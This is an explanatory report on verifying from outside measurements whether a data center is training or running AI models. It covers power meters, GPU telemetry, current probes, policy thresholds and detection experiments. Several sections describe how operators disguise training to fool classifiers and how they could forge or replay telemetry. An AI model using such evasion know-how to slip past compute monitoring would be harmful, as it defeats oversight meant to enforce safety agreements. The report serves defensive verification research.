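# Inferring the purpose of computation in a data center from outside measurements

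## Data center workloads and what an outsider can measure

A data center is a building or campus that houses many computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. One that draws 100 megawatts of electricity could be training a new artificial intelligence (AI) model, using a finished model to answer questions for millions of people, or running a scientific simulation. The operator, who runs the data center and controls its software, knows which. The verifier, an outside party that wants to check, usually cannot read that software and has to rely on physical evidence: the electricity that goes in, the heat that comes out, the traffic on the network cables and the readings of sensors on the chips. Researchers call the effort to learn from such evidence compute verification, where "compute" means computing power.

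People want to know what a data center is computing because some rules treat one kind of work differently from another. A US executive order in force from October 2023 to January 2025 required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. One proposed international agreement would restrict large training runs but allow the use of finished models. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) point out in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that such rules depend on being able to tell training from other work. "Purpose" can also mean whom the work serves or why someone ordered it, which is harder to determine.

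### Chips, clusters and tenants

Graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar chips, known as AI accelerators, do most of the computation. They carry out thousands of multiplications at once, which suits the matrix arithmetic inside AI models. Their power draw depends on the job and its settings. Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, measured a server with eight H100 chips from the US company Nvidia. It drew a median of 7.9 kilowatts while training a language model and 1.9 kilowatts when idle. While training an image classifier, it drew 4.7 or 6.3 kilowatts, depending only on how many images the chips processed per step. An outsider who measures power draw can therefore learn something about how busy the machines are, but very little about what job they are running.

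A cluster connects thousands of such chips over a fast network so that they can work on one job. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, by Ardestani, Piga and colleagues at Meta (2026), describes one of the company's clusters, which has five buildings of about 30 megawatts each and about 83,000 Nvidia GB200 chips. At that density, a 100-megawatt site would hold about 55,000. Each chip has an 800-gigabit-per-second connection to the other chips and a separate 200-gigabit-per-second connection for everything else. The cluster can run training or inference jobs, so a verifier could not tell which it was running even from a complete inventory of the hardware.

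The user of a data center's chips often does not own them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes how many AI developers rent large clusters from cloud companies because building one costs so much, while others have their own data centers or an exclusive partner. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the guide to a public database of large AI data centers, researchers there sometimes cannot tell who uses a site or how much of it they use, because the deals are often secret.

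### A training step

A current AI model is a neural network, a long series of matrix multiplications. The numbers in the matrices are its parameters, or weights, and a large model has billions of them. Training sets the weights by repeating one step thousands or millions of times.

A training step begins with the forward pass, in which the chips run a batch of examples through the network and compare its predictions with the correct answers. In the backward pass, they go through the layers in reverse and calculate the gradients, which measure how a small change in each parameter would affect the error. Rahman and Tajdari note that the backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. In both passes, the chips use each number they fetch from memory in many multiplications, so the speed of the arithmetic units limits how fast the work runs, and power draw is high.

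The chips then exchange gradients. Different chips have processed different examples, so they must combine their gradients to keep their copies of the model the same. The network limits the speed of this step, so much of the arithmetic hardware sits idle and power falls. *EasyRider* (2026), which describes a rack power supply that absorbs such swings, gives the example of a job on 50,000 GPUs that might draw 35 megawatts while it computes and 7 megawatts while it communicates. On each chip, power drops within milliseconds. Good software runs part of the exchange at the same time as arithmetic, which makes the drop smaller.

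The step ends with the optimizer update, in which the chips use the combined gradients to change the parameters. The update takes little arithmetic per parameter, but the chips have to read and rewrite every parameter, so its speed is limited by memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between a chip and its memory. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, therefore expect the update to be electrically quieter than the other phases. They point out that inference has neither a backward pass nor an update.

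After the update the cycle starts again. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) models it as a high-power phase of arithmetic alternating with a low-power phase of synchronization. In large runs the cycle repeats about once a second, a rate researchers call the cadence. Because every chip waits for the slowest, the power swings of thousands of chips coincide and add up, and the rhythm of a single job can appear in the power feed of the whole building. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) lists overheating chips, slow components and congested links as causes of irregularity in this rhythm, lengthening steps for seconds to hours at a time. Fine-tuning, which continues the training of an existing model on a smaller set of data, goes through the same cycle.

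### Prefill and decode

Inference runs a trained model without changing its parameters. It uses only the forward pass, which in a language model has two distinct phases. During prefill, the chips process all the prompt's tokens (words or fragments of words) in parallel and store intermediate results in a key-value cache. During decode, they generate the answer one token at a time, reading the model's parameters again for each new token.

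Either memory bandwidth or arithmetic speed limits a workload, depending on how many operations the chip performs for each byte it fetches from memory. For Nvidia's H200, memory bandwidth is the limit below about 206 operations per byte and arithmetic speed is the limit above that, according to *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026). A chip that decodes for a single user fetches a two-byte parameter and uses it for one multiplication and one addition, or one operation per byte. In the prefill of a 1,000-token prompt, the chip uses the same parameter for 1,000 multiplications and 1,000 additions, or 1,000 operations per byte. So arithmetic speed limits prefill, and memory bandwidth limits decode.

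Operators narrow the gap by decoding for many users in one batch. But each user has a separate cache, and memory still limits the work on those caches at any batch size, as *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Reasoning models, which write long intermediate text before they answer, spend a larger share of their time in decode, according to *Understanding Inference Scaling for LLMs* (2026).

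Prefill, like the forward pass of training, involves dense arithmetic and draws high power. A snapshot would hardly distinguish the two, so a verifier has to look at the sequence over time. Users' requests arrive irregularly, and serving software adds them to the batch and drops them from it at every step. Kimpson and colleagues therefore make the reasonable assumption in their model that decode appears as noise across a broad band of frequencies, without the regular cycle of a training run.

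### Measuring points, from orbit to the chip

| Measuring point | What it yields | Who controls the instrument | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | Images of buildings, cooling plant, generators and substations | Verifier | None |
| Utility connection | Records of electricity use | Utility company | The utility's cooperation |
| Facility meter | Power of the site or of a group of racks, up to many readings a second | Verifier, if it installs its own; otherwise operator | Entry to the site and protection against tampering |
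| Network cable | Data that passes between chips | Ideally a device that both sides have vetted | Installation inside the cluster |
| Chip supply | Current into a single chip, up to millions of readings a second | Verifier | Physical access to the server, probably continuing |
| Chip telemetry | Utilization, memory use, temperature, clock speed and power, about once a second | Whoever controls the system software | A data link, plus protection against forged readings |

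Satellites can photograph a data center without anyone's permission. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100 chips, because sites above that size need cooling equipment that is unusual on such a small building. The 100-megawatt site would stand out unless someone made a serious effort to hide it. Aircraft can get a closer view but need access to the airspace. Both methods show only the exterior, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods.

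Utility records can show a load that hardly changes between day and night. Data centers have that profile, but so do cryptocurrency mines, refrigerated buildings and factories that run around the clock. Some sites also generate electricity on their side of the utility's meter, so the records omit part of the load.

Inside the data center's fence, a meter's speed matters as much as its position. Ardestani and colleagues report that at Meta's site, the power supply in each rack passes on a reading every 100 milliseconds and averages the readings over one second, and the monitoring system logs a value every few seconds. Averaging over one second almost erases a cycle that lasts one second, so an operator's ordinary power records may lack the rhythm that marks a training run, even when nobody has tampered with them. A verifier would get better data by clamping its own faster meter to the supply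 cable.

Network taps give the verifier more direct evidence of the computation because they intercept what the chips send one another. Baker and colleagues think engineers could add some versions to existing clusters, while the strongest would need new hardware next to the chips.

Computation can be measured at the chip with a physical probe or through telemetry. Gargiulo and Kulp clamp a current probe around the power cables of one GPU and take ten million readings a second. The verifier owns the probe, so an operator can change its readings only by changing the computation. This method requires physical access and probably a lasting presence on site. Telemetry is far easier to obtain. Rahman and Tajdari use nine readings available on every Nvidia GPU of the past several generations. But the operator controls the software that collects these readings and could make it invent values or replay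 those from an approved job.

The measuring point closest to the computation is also the easiest for an operator to falsify. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) distinguishes measurements that rely on the operator's own chips from those that don't. Readings from a meter on the power feed, or from an antenna, microphone or thermal camera beside the rack, don't pass through any chip or program the operator controls.

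### Three parties who might ask

How much an observer can trust telemetry depends on who the observer is. A cloud provider monitoring a tenant controls the hardware and system software that produce the telemetry, while the tenant controls only its own programs. According to Heim and colleagues, providers also have the number and type of chips rented and the hours of use, which they need for billing, and the power and network load, which they need for maintenance. Tenants can hardly falsify the billing data. But cloud systems are designed to keep tenants' code and data hidden from the provider, and the provider can monitor only its own machines.

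A regulator that watches an operator is in a weaker technical position because the operator controls all the software and decides what runs when. To use telemetry, the regulator would need chips whose readings the operator cannot switch off, alter or replace. Its legal position is stronger because, as Shavit (2023) observes of domestic oversight in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, it can demand records and impose civil or criminal penalties.

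A state that watches a rival has no such legal powers. It depends on what the rival has agreed to, and the rival may use government hackers and interfere with the chip supply. Equipment that the verifier brings in could also leak the rival's secrets, so Baker and colleagues call for devices that both sides have vetted. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, stress that physical inspections can often substitute for technical tools that do not exist yet. As a precedent, Russia allowed random US inspections of its missiles under the START treaties. Without any agreement, the watching state must rely mainly on satellites and its intelligence services.

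### Detection and false alarms

Anyone using a test for prohibited work needs to know its detection rate, which is the share of prohibited jobs it flags, and its false-alarm rate, which is the share of permitted jobs it flags. Suppose a data center runs 1,020 jobs in a month, of which 20 are prohibited training. A test with a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5% flags 19 of the prohibited jobs and 50 of the permitted ones, so 50 of its 69 alarms are false. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would flag only 10 permitted jobs, and 19 of its 29 alarms would be correct. The false-alarm rate matters more the rarer prohibited work is. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high when an error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

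Many tests produce a score, and the verifier chooses the threshold above which a score counts as suspicious. A lower threshold catches more prohibited work but also flags more permitted work. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for covert training to accept extra false alarms to avoid missing any. They expect a cloud provider to set the threshold higher so that fewer legitimate customers are falsely flagged.

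Comparisons between experiments also have to account for whether a false-alarm rate is per window, per training run or per day. A test applied to separate five-second windows of a recording produces 17,280 results a day, so a false-alarm rate of 1% per window means about 170 false flags a day. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) raises an alarm only when the test flags three of five consecutive windows.

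### How the proposals developed

In 2023 Shavit proposed an early, detailed scheme in which chip firmware would store occasional snapshots of a model's weights, developers would keep training transcripts that explain the snapshots, and governments would track chips through the supply chain so that nobody could amass uncounted ones. In 2024 Heim and colleagues argued that cloud companies could classify workloads from data they mostly already held. The reports that circulated in 2025 addressed the harder case of rival states. Scher and Thiergart's report was dated November 2024 and posted as a preprint in June 2025. In July, Baker and colleagues described six layers of verification: security features in chips, network taps, analog sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They cautioned that many of the technologies had yet to be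 built or seriously tested. In 2026, four experiments examined operators who try to hide training. They covered telemetry (Rahman and Tajdari, June), the current of a single chip (Gargiulo and Kulp, September), simulated facility power (Kimpson and colleagues, October), and whether a chip's current matches the work its operator has declared (Kimpson, November). The largest real machine in any of them had eight GPUs.

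## Four things that the purpose of a computation can mean

People who ask what a data center is doing may want to know a quantity, a workload type, an end use or an intent. The quantity is the number of arithmetic operations the chips carried out. The workload type is the kind of computation, such as training, inference or a scientific simulation. The end use is the activity that the output serves, such as planning deliveries or choosing targets for an air strike. The intent is what the operator or tenant wants to achieve through that activity.

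A verifier can conclude little about a workload from a count of operations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would ban training runs at 10²⁴ operations. In its example, a run of 10²² operations takes 16 H100 chips about a week. At that rate, 50,000 H100s would reach the treaty's threshold in five or six hours. A large data center would pass it every few days even if it only answered customers' questions. A low count is more useful, because a site that performed 10²³ operations in a year cannot have completed a run of 10²⁴ on its own that year. Scher and Thiergart build on this with "compute accounting", in which the operator keeps a register of its work and the verifier confirms that too few chip-hours are left over for a prohibited run.

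Knowing the workload type does not tell a verifier the end use. If the workload is inference on a language model, the model might be translating a hospital's letters or an army's intercepted radio messages, and the arithmetic would be much the same. Similarly, a training run on aerial photographs could produce a model that counts cattle or one that finds tanks. Even when the verifier knows the end use, the intent can remain unknown. An army that uses a model to plan fuel deliveries may be preparing an exercise or an invasion.

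### What a verifier must know to apply each rule

Most existing rules combine quantity with workload type. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares this threshold with the lapsed US executive order and the emerging British code of practice, and finds that none of the three imposes any duty on inference. To apply such a threshold, a verifier has to count operations, separate training from other workloads, and attribute the training to a particular model. Regulators currently rely on the developer's own figures. An earlier paper, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), found that none of the EU, the US and the UK had an independent technical means of checking them.

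The US order also contained a rule that hardly depended on workload. It required cloud providers to report clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second with network links above 100 gigabits per second. That is roughly 100,000 H100s, and an inspector could apply the rule by counting chips and looking at cables. A June 2026 framework proposed by the AI company Anthropic (2026) would cover developers whose models need more than 10²⁵ training operations and who either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. An inspector could check the financial criteria from company accounts, without measuring computation.

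Bans on large training runs require the same information as thresholds, but mistakes have worse consequences. The draft treaty's limit is slightly below the 3 × 10²⁴ operations used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) surveys several similar proposals. One of them, by Bilge, would reserve development above 10²³ operations for a joint international laboratory and forbid everyone to exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵. Between those limits, a run would be legal only in the joint laboratory, so the verifier would also have to know who ran it.

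Limits on military use depend on end use. Baker and colleagues include military limits among the rules that states might want to verify, and export controls on AI chips already rest on the assumption that someone can check end use after a sale. Ansari's earlier paper points out that the controls provide no way to do this. Proposals for identity checks on cloud customers come closest to addressing intent, because providers would record each customer's stated purpose, but a customer who meant harm would be unlikely to say so.

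Baker and colleagues caution that a verifier may prove that a model's training stayed under some number of operations without showing that the limit addresses the danger that motivated the policy. Lawmakers regulate the quantity of computation and the type of workload partly because these are easier to check than the things they care about.

### Delaying pretraining and delaying use

Two commitments by Anthropic show why it matters which kind of purpose a rule concerns. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), called for laws to slow the development of the most advanced AI and described steps the company was already taking. Anthropic is delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. Pretraining is the first and usually the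 largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a large, general body of data. Lotz (2026) reported the other step in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to improve the capabilities of future models.

The pretraining delay concerns workload type. To verify it, an outsider would check that no very large training run is under way on any of the machines Anthropic owns or rents. Other training continues, including post-training, the later stages that turn a pretrained model into a useful assistant or agent. Post-training also changes the weights, so the verifier would have to distinguish it from pretraining, probably by its size and duration.

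StanislavKrym (2026) reproduced the announcement in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a post on the web forum LessWrong. A commenter there asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway. The commenter gave no evidence that this happened, but if it had, the chips would have done the same work as under a deliberate delay, with a different intent.

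The 14-day wait concerns end use. In that time, staff could run the new model for safety tests, but giving it a different task, such as improving the code that trains its successor, would be a breach. Both uses are inference with the same weights on the same chips, so to detect a breach, an auditor would need to see the requests or know where the answers went.

The phrase "meant to improve" also refers to intent. A researcher might study how a model reasons in order to make it safer and end up making it more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, avoid part of this problem by classifying work by its effects. They propose that AI companies publish audited accounts of how they use their chips and cap the share that goes to capabilities research, for example at 15%. Any job that improves capabilities would count toward the cap, even if it also improved safety.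 An auditor would have to predict the effects of research instead of judging anyone's motives. Larsen and Dean admit that they have no crisp definition and that there are many edge cases.

A cap and a waiting period also require different records. To check a cap, an auditor needs to know how much computation went to each end use. That quantity hardly matters for a waiting period, where the auditor needs to know which model did the research and how old it was. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) slightly favor the cap but say they may change their minds.

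If one set of forecasts is right, the 14-day wait, which is harder to check from outside than the pretraining delay, would also have the larger effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the pretraining delay would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research continues, though this is probably a slight underestimate. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait throughout a period of rapid AI progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. These forecasts have wide uncertainty, and they compare a single delay with a lasting practice.

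### Reinforcement learning

Much of post-training is reinforcement learning. A model generates attempts at solving problems, known as rollouts, and a program or another model scores them. The chips then update the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely, and the updated model generates the next batch. Reinforcement learning therefore combines ordinary inference, which generates the rollouts, with ordinary training, which updates the weights.

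The split between generation and training depends on how the developer runs the loop. If the forward pass for one token is one unit of arithmetic, generating a token takes one unit and training on it takes three: one for the forward pass and two for the backward pass. If the developer trains once on every token, generation makes up a quarter of the arithmetic. If the developer keeps only one attempt in four, the chips spend four units on generation for every three on training, and generation makes up 57%. Generation typically takes an even larger share of the time, because memory bandwidth limits decoding speed.

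Whether generation counts as part of post-training matters for any rule that sets a numerical limit. For example, under a limit of 10²³ operations on post-training, a run might keep one in four of the attempts it generates and spend 0.8 × 10²³ operations on updates. Generating the attempts adds about 1.1 × 10²³ operations. The run is within the limit if only the updates count, but almost twice the limit if generation counts too.

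A verifier here needs to determine the workload type and then the quantity, but must judge the type over the whole reinforcement learning loop, because a short recording might contain only decode. According to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), reinforcement learning also requires fewer exchanges of parameter updates between devices, so the traffic that marks conventional training occurs less often. Under a rule about end use, it makes no difference whether rollouts are labeled training or inference. Larsen and Dean list them as internal inference, but still count them as capabilities work when they help train a more capable model.

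### Inference that produces training data

A model can also write training material for a different model. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Anthropic uses its Mythos 5 model and an unreleased model called Model 2 heavily within the company for coding, agentic work and data generation. Generating the data involves only inference, and the training happens later, perhaps at another site.

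Counting operations in that later run can be misleading. In distillation, a smaller model (the student) learns from the outputs of a larger one (the teacher) and gains some of its abilities with much less computation than the teacher needed. Ansari's earlier paper cites a warning by Pistillo and Villalobos that a student could therefore stay below a regulatory threshold that its teacher exceeded. To apply the threshold sensibly, a verifier would need to know what the teacher's inference was used for as well as how much computation the student's training took.

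That end use may not be decided yet when the chips do the work. A customer's conversation with a chatbot is inference that serves the customer, but the company may later decide to train on it. In Larsen and Dean's invented example of a company's accounts, about 2% of computing power goes to conversations that later become training material. They therefore propose that companies record whether each piece of inference feeds into training. Measurements taken during a conversation cannot show this if the company decides only afterwards.

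### Permitted fine-tuning

With fine-tuning, the workload type is usually clear, because the chips go through the full training cycle. A verifier still needs to know how much computation the run used and which model it started from. The draft treaty would let people keep using models whose weights are already public, since nobody can recall them. To prevent large modifications, it would prohibit post-training of such models above 10²³ operations and require monitoring of training runs from 10²² upward.

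Ansari's earlier paper reports that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computation of pretraining. For DeepSeek-V3, 1% would be 3 × 10²² operations, enough for the treaty to require monitoring but well below the ban. A test that recognized training perfectly would flag this legal run as well as an illegal one, so every legal run would cause a false alarm. If a developer fine-tuned the same weights in four runs of that size, the total would be 1.2 × 10²³ operations, and whether that breaks the limit depends on whether the rule treats the result as one model or four. Ansari notes that "distinct model" has no clear meaning when developers refine a model step by step.

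The quantity also doesn't show what the model learned. The treaty would let its inspectors see the training data of monitored runs, under restrictions to protect trade secrets and personal information. This data is evidence of end use, because an inspector could use it to tell a run on tax forms from one on computer viruses.

### AI agents that do AI research

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor. An agent that works on AI research reads papers, writes training code, starts experiments and interprets the results. All of the agent's own computation is inference, so a rule that restricts only training would not apply to that computation.

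Inference may contribute a lot to building the next model. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's research had accelerated over the past year and that AI itself accounted for 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below 50%, arguing that a company with faster researchers would also give them more chips for experiments. Tadepalli models progress as proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labor includes the work of AI agents and compute means the chips that run experiments. In this model, doubling labor alone makes progress about 46% faster (2^0.55 ≈ 1.46), while doubling both makes it twice as fast. On either estimate, inference does a substantial part of the work, but experiments remain a bottleneck. Many of them involve training small models, which a verifier might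 be able to observe.

The verifier needs to know the end use of the agents' computation, because agents that speed up a training program and agents that repair a customer's website both produce code by prefill and decode. Dean and Larsen's website for their proposal describes a log, kept by the operator, that would link each piece of internal inference to the research jobs it launched so that an auditor could trace the connection. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic scheme would not withstand determined misreporting, but they think further auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%. Nobody has yet tested that figure in a working company.

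### Whether the line between training and inference is worth keeping

These cases have led some researchers to doubt that governments should base rules on the line between training and inference at all. Ansari wrote in an earlier paper, from April 2026, that the line may become unreliable as fine-tuning grows more powerful and developers gain more capability from inference. Technical tests for training work only while the two workloads leave different traces, and Ansari expects the difference to shrink as the workloads' designs converge.

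A model often gives better answers if it reasons for longer or tries a problem many times and selects the best attempt. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a developer could use this to make a model below a training threshold perform as well as models above it. Ansari's *Beyond Training* gives a hypothetical example in which a capability that would otherwise take 10²⁶ training operations needs only 10²⁴ if the developer uses more computation for inference. Computation is in fact shifting toward inference. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* cites a reported ratio of one unit of training to four of inference. At that ratio, a rule about training would cover only a fifth of the computation.

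However, more inference amplifies a model that somebody has already trained, so a limit on training still restricts what there is to amplify, though more loosely each year. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* itself noted that many techniques of early 2025 hit plateaus. A developer who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times its usual inference might have been unable to use most of it, though better methods may have since raised that limit. A threshold that included inference would also have problems, because inference accumulates with every user. A harmless but popular chatbot could cross the threshold while a dangerous model with few users stayed below it.

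In *Beyond Training*, Ansari also keeps training thresholds, calling them necessary but not sufficient, as a first screen for models that deserve a closer look. Scher and Thiergart likewise treat the size of a pretraining run as a proxy for risk and expect that agreements may later have to cover post-training or inference. They also describe a physical way to enforce limits on training. Inspectors could let groups of, say, 128 chips exchange data freely among themselves but restrict each group's outside connection so that it could carry text but not training gradients. The chips could then serve users efficiently but could not efficiently join a large training run, and inspectors would not have to read the operator's code.

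The strongest reason to keep the line may be that the alternatives are weak between rival states. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari reviewed 20 mechanisms for governing inference, 15 of which already have a technical basis in commercial products. But Ansari rated none of them adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself.

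## Recognizing training from the signals of a single chip

Training leaves traces on a single chip that inference does not, because only training includes a backward pass and an optimizer update. Three experiments in 2026 tested how reliably a verifier can recognize these traces, both when the operator is honest and when the operator tries to hide them.

### What the backward pass and the update look like

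Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-PowerTrace*, recorded the power draw of GPUs ten times a second during 1,788 fine-tuning runs and 405 inference runs. In their recordings, the forward pass appears as a short stretch of high power and the backward pass as a longer stretch in which power varies more. The backward pass is longer because a typical layer needs one matrix multiplication in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. Those two calculate how the error depends on the layer's weights and on its input, and the chip needs the result for the input to continue to the layer before it.

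*A principled approach for energy-efficient training via phase-aware GPU frequency tuning* (Braga, Kemme and colleagues, 2026) timed these phases for six language models on a server with four Nvidia A100 chips. The forward pass took 29–34% of the time, the backward pass took 58–65%, and the weight update and the synchronization between chips together took 3–11%.

The update is short, but it stands out because the chip spends it moving data. *FORGE* (Kukreja, Prasad et al., 2026) describes a standard update that performs about a dozen arithmetic operations on each parameter and moves about 16 bytes to or from memory for it. That is less than one operation per byte, whereas an H200 needs about 206 before arithmetic becomes the limit. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the chip moves about 128 gigabytes, which takes roughly 50 milliseconds at the speed measured in *FORGE* for a common version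 of the update on an H200. Most of the arithmetic circuits are idle during that time, so the power draw dips.

A detector has to track how a chip's signals change over time, because neither a repeating pattern nor the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic at a given moment is enough to identify training. Inference can repeat too. Wang and colleagues found that when a server keeps a constant number of requests in progress, requests that start together finish at about the same time, and new ones replace them together. Power then rises and falls in a regular cycle of prefill and decode. Rahman and Tajdari tested 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100, and in 101 of them the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic was within the range they had measured for training.

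Copos and Peisert (2020), in *Catch Me If You Can*, identified scientific programs from the power draw of a 36-node supercomputer rack, and up to 97% of their identifications were correct. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, used seven GPU sensor readings to tell 26 types of neural network apart with up to 93% accuracy. Neither team tested its method against users who tried to hide their work.

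### Telemetry once a second

Rahman and Tajdari collected telemetry from 1,404 runs, totaling about 117 GPU-hours, on nine types of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as physics simulations, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. Once a second, they recorded how busy the chip and its memory were, how much memory was in use, the power draw, the temperature, two clock speeds, and the traffic to and from the host computer.

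They cut the recordings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 features of each window, such as the average power, how much it varied and how strongly it repeated. A random forest, a collection of 400 decision trees, then classified the windows. Each tree sorts a window by a series of yes-or-no questions and votes on its class. In the version meant for use, one forest separates AI work from other work, and a second separates training from inference. The second forest does not use absolute levels of power and memory use, which depend on the model and the chip and which an operator could adjust.

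The random forest classified 98.2% of windows correctly. It flagged 98.9% of the training windows and 3.06% of the others. At that false-alarm rate, a GPU that did only permitted work would produce about 88 false flags a day, so a verifier would have to combine results from many windows before acting.

Rahman and Tajdari also trained the classifier on eight types of GPU and tested it on the ninth, where it correctly classified more than 99% of undisguised work. But a classifier trained on a single consumer GPU often got fewer than half of the windows from data-center chips right. A verifier would therefore need recordings from a variety of hardware, but not necessarily from the type it wants to monitor.

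These results are surprisingly good for such slow readings. A dip of 50 milliseconds can fall between two readings a second apart, and the power sensor has gaps of its own. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested over 70 Nvidia GPUs, some against an external meter, and found that the built-in sensor on the A100 and H100 measured power for only 25% of the running time. Readings for one A100 program that repeated the same burst of work ranged from 80 to 200 watts. These errors matter less over longer periods. Rahman and Tajdari compared telemetry from one desktop GPU with a smart plug at the wall, and for ordinary workloads each extra watt in the telemetry corresponded to an extra 0.97 watts at the plug. Their classifier probably relies more on patterns lasting seconds or minutes than on individual updates.

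### Telemetry from disguised training

About half of the training runs, 421 of 867, were designed to look like something else. In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari designed new disguises to fool the current classifier, then retrained it on examples of them. They tried 20 families of disguise in total.

A classifier given examples only of ordinary work did badly, recognizing anywhere from none to all of the hidden training, depending on the disguise. Given examples of a disguise, it detected that disguise every time. Because an operator could invent a new disguise, the most informative test is the one in which the classifier had examples of other disguises but not of the one being tested. In that test, it detected an average of 95% of training across the disguise families designed without knowledge of the classifier, and 59% in the worst of those families. On servers with several GPUs,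 it detected at least 99.6%, because chips that train together also exchange data in characteristic ways.

In the last round, the evader could inspect the classifier's inner workings. Some of the resulting disguises escaped the existing classifier up to 94% of the time. After retraining on other disguises from that round, the classifier detected an average of 87% of hidden training in one of the two new families and 43% in the other. Rahman and Tajdari compare this round to a disaster in which a developer infiltrates the regulator and steals its classifier, which is a realistic danger between rival states. They also published their classifier and invited others to defeat it. This should improve the method, but it lets an operator practice on a classifier similar to the real one. A verifier would have to keep its own version secret and retrain it regularly.

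Rahman and Tajdari expect detection to win in the long run because training on a given number of tokens takes about three times as much computation as inference on them, and no disguise can remove this extra work. But a verifier who does not know how many tokens a chip has processed cannot tell whether it trained on a million tokens or ran inference on three million. The verifier can use the extra computation to identify training only with an independent record of how much inference the chip did.

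In the experiment, several disguises kept the host computer's CPU busy. On the desktop machine, this raised power use outside the GPU to 180–230 watts, compared with 68–80 watts for ordinary AI and scientific work. GPU telemetry does not include that power, but it is easy to measure with a meter at the wall.

### Why telemetry needs protection from the operator

These detection rates apply only if the readings are genuine. An operator who controls the system software could forge readings that look ordinary, and a better classifier would not help because it would receive the same forged data.

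Rahman and Tajdari identify three points that need protection. The monitoring program must get its values from a source the operator cannot alter. The chip must sign the values before sending them, with a fresh code each time, so that nobody can substitute an old recording. The verifier needs proof that the monitoring program is the original, because an operator could replace it with one that labels everything as inference. Protected hardware could provide these guarantees, as the section on attestation explains, but Rahman and Tajdari did not build or test it.

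*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores how a verifier without trusted readings could use test computations to estimate how heavily a chip is in use. The timing of these computations changes when other work competes for the chip or its memory. The resulting delays could help catch an operator who says that a busy chip is idle, but they are weaker evidence about whether the chip is training.

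### A current probe on the power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp avoided the operator's software by clamping their own current probe to one H200 GPU. The probe is a Rogowski coil, a loop of wire that picks up the magnetic field of a changing current, so it records changes in the current but not its steady level. It takes ten million readings a second of this one quantity.

They made 930 recordings of five seconds each. Seventeen language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters each ran inference and three kinds of training, with ten recordings per task. The other 250 recordings covered 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle chip. From each recording they calculated 30 features, none of which depends on the strength of the current. Most describe how the signal's power is distributed across frequencies. They passed these features to a two-stage random forest like the one for telemetry.

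On recordings from models absent from its training data, the forest assigned the right class (training, inference or non-AI) 97% of the time. Labeling every recording "training" would have been right 55% of the time. Gargiulo and Kulp found that the optimizer update was the most recognizable part of a training step. It was quieter than the forward and backward passes around it and had a larger share of low frequencies.

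The high sampling rate mattered little. Almost all of the signal's power was below 20 kilohertz, and when Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one reading in 256, accuracy was still about 95%. Needing fewer readings makes it easier to monitor many chips. At two bytes per reading, ten million readings a second produce 20 megabytes a second per chip, or about 1.1 terabytes a second for a site with 55,000 chips. Keeping one reading in 256 would reduce that to about 4 gigabytes a second.

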